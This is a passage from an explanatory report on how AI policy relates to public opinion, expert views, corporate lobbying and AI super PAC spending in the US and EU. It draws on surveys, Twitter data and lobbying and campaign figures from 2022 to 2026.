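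People seem to have modest expectations of consultations. In an OECD survey cited by Aaronson and Moreno, only 32% of people, on average across member countries, thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

### What officials and experts think

Officials may share the public's worries without having listened to the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Between surveys, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

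Public concern jumped at about the same time. Officials may have been responding to voters, but they had also seen ChatGPT and read the same news.

These officials had little power over AI companies. Most thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

Newer evidence from Congress shows a wider split between the parties. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for an AI booster (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters appear less divided, since about seven in ten Americans oppose data centers near them and Persily saw little difference between the parties where voters approved restrictions. Republican members of Congress therefore seem further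 from their own voters on this issue than Democrats are. Rouhandeh links this to the Trump administration's decision to stake its economic programme on AI. The scores are a magazine's judgement of politicians' records, so they don't show what members privately think.

Governments that rely on AI researchers may hear less worry about AI than the public feels. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 researchers and 400 American registered voters about 18 possible harms from AI, ranging from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the harms were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and were keener to slow AI down.

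But only about 15% of the researchers thought technology companies should manage the risks of advanced AI, compared with about 26% of voters. Similarly, Lundgren and Tallberg's elite respondents in seven countries put less weight on safety than other people did, but they also liked self-regulation less.

The researchers in this survey may not be typical, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 and only 120 agreed to take part. The views a government hears also depend on which experts it consults. Specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, have been warning ministers about growing risks.

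### Whether Congress takes up what people talk about

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used Twitter data from 2017 to 2019 to test whether the public leads politicians' attention to AI. The data included 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress. Members posted about 6.7 tweets about AI in a typical week. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large weekly change, members posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%.

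The link varied by subject. A similar rise in public tweets about innovation and the economy was associated with a 20% increase in tweets from Congress on the same subject. The increases for ethics (13%) and competition with China (4%) were not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence on attention to AI's ethical and social risks, contrary to what advocates of public participation might hope.

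The results don't rule out such influence. Members posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. The difference between 13% and 20% could easily be chance. People who tweet with #AI are unlikely to resemble the general public. About 19% of their tweets concerned innovation and 5% concerned ethics, so many of these people were probably enthusiasts or selling something.

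The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics nevertheless grew from almost zero to about half over the three years, while the share of the public's AI tweets that did so rose only slightly. Members probably picked up the subject from academics, journalists and campaign groups, which would mean that elites influenced Congress towards caution.

Ordinary people may not need technical knowledge to get politicians' attention on AI if they have a good story to tell. In a field experiment, Schiff (2023) and a co-author sent US state legislators information about AI policy and recorded whether they clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Compared with a control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Clicks and sign-ups are weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, however.

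### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies can hire lobbyists as well as respond to consultations. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reports that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

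Companies that specialise in AI are increasing their lobbying spending fastest. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent the most of any large technology company in those three months, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), but this was only slightly more than the $5.8 million reported a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). The companies' totals also cover subjects such as taxes, trade and privacy, so not all of this money concerned AI.

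The effect of this spending is much harder to determine. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter article, argues that the federal government has rewarded the biggest spenders by supporting data centers and reversing a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, increased its lobbying budget sevenfold to $4.9 million in 2025. But the administration had its own reasons to promote American technology and might have made both decisions without the lobbying. The industry also failed in 2025 to get the ban on state AI laws that was one of its main goals.

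Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Voters had few chances to push back while the AI Act was taking shape. In *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the EU's process heavily technocratic because only the Commission can propose laws, and note that the EU developed and passed the act entirely between the 2019 and 2024 European elections. However, members of the Parliament knew that they would face voters soon after the final vote.

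Comparing draft laws with companies' requests gives better evidence of influence than lobbying spending does. Documents published by Time magazine in 2023 show that OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The text that the Parliament later approved matched OpenAI's position on this point, but it also added new duties for the models behind such systems.

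As with public opinion, a match between what a group requested and what a law says doesn't prove that the group influenced the law. To test for influence, researchers would need to compare many requests, including some that only companies made, and see how often each kind succeeded. Hardly anyone has done this for AI laws.

### Campaign money

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The money came from two rival camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

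Their largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes. Leading the Future therefore didn't get a candidate who clearly shared its views. Other groups also spent heavily in the race, so the AI groups' spending may not have decided the result.

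Both camps then became more cautious. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, where money can do little to change who wins but may earn some goodwill from the winner.

The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent made the spending a campaign issue, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

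Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose by 23% in a quarter when campaign spending stayed low. This fits Culpepper's theory that business does best out of public view, but only roughly, because different companies and donors paid for the two activities, and pending bills in Congress gave companies another reason to lobby.

### Expertise, and companies that ask for rules

Officials can talk to AI companies and still listen to the public. People who want the government to prevent dangerous AI probably also want the rules to work, and companies know things about their models that nobody else does. In or before 2023, Weichert and colleagues interviewed 15 scientists and engineers in American policy jobs. Many knew their own fields well, but the group had only limited knowledge of major AI regulations. Officials with less technical training probably need even more help.

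People with expertise in AI often have a stake in AI policy. Aaronson and Moreno observe that officials rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI. Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring their own specialists, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute, though such institutes still need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

Companies also disagree about regulation. Public First's spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an American AI safety group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the subjects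 Anthropic lobbied on in the second quarter.

A company that asks for regulation may sincerely worry about AI and still prefer rules that suit it. For example, large developers can afford expensive safety tests more easily than small competitors can. So if a government adopts rules that both Anthropic and most voters support, it is hard to tell whom it was following. The best evidence would be how governments treat provisions that voters want and every major developer opposes, which might include strong penalties or a power to stop a model's release.

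Pro-AI groups still outspend sceptical ones. Rouhandeh counts over $29 million in direct campaign spending by pro-AI groups, compared with less than $10 million that sceptical groups spent attacking candidates. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out some spending, including the sceptics' support for their own candidates.

### Whether leaders and companies shape what people fear

Some of the views policymakers hear from the public may have originated with policymakers or companies. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that when an issue divides the parties, people tend to adopt the views of their own party's leaders. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff find in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that American AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first but became more partisan, so party leaders may come to have more influence on public opinion about AI.

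So far there is little sign that leaders have moved national opinion on AI much, though they may have influenced particular groups. In the Twitter data, a large rise in AI tweets from Congress was accompanied by only about 2% more tweets from the public. The parties' members of Congress are much further apart on data centers than their voters are. National concern about AI hardly changed while federal policy reversed direction.

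Academics may influence opinion more than politicians do. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary results suggest that academics were steering the debate about AI while politicians were relatively quiet, and that the debate had become more focused on risks. The articles show what newspaper readers could see, but they can't show whether it changed readers' minds.

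AI companies advertise useful products, but some of their leaders also predict mass job losses or disaster. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If people are worried because of what AI companies have told them, a government that responds to public fear is also responding indirectly to the companies.

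Fear that comes from AI companies' statements isn't necessarily unreasonable, since the companies may be right. Those statements also can't explain all of the public's fear, because people have their own experience of AI at work and of electricity bills near data centers. Researchers could estimate the companies' influence by asking the same people about AI before and after a prominent warning, and comparing those who heard it with those who didn't. They would also have to check whether the people who heard it were already more worried.
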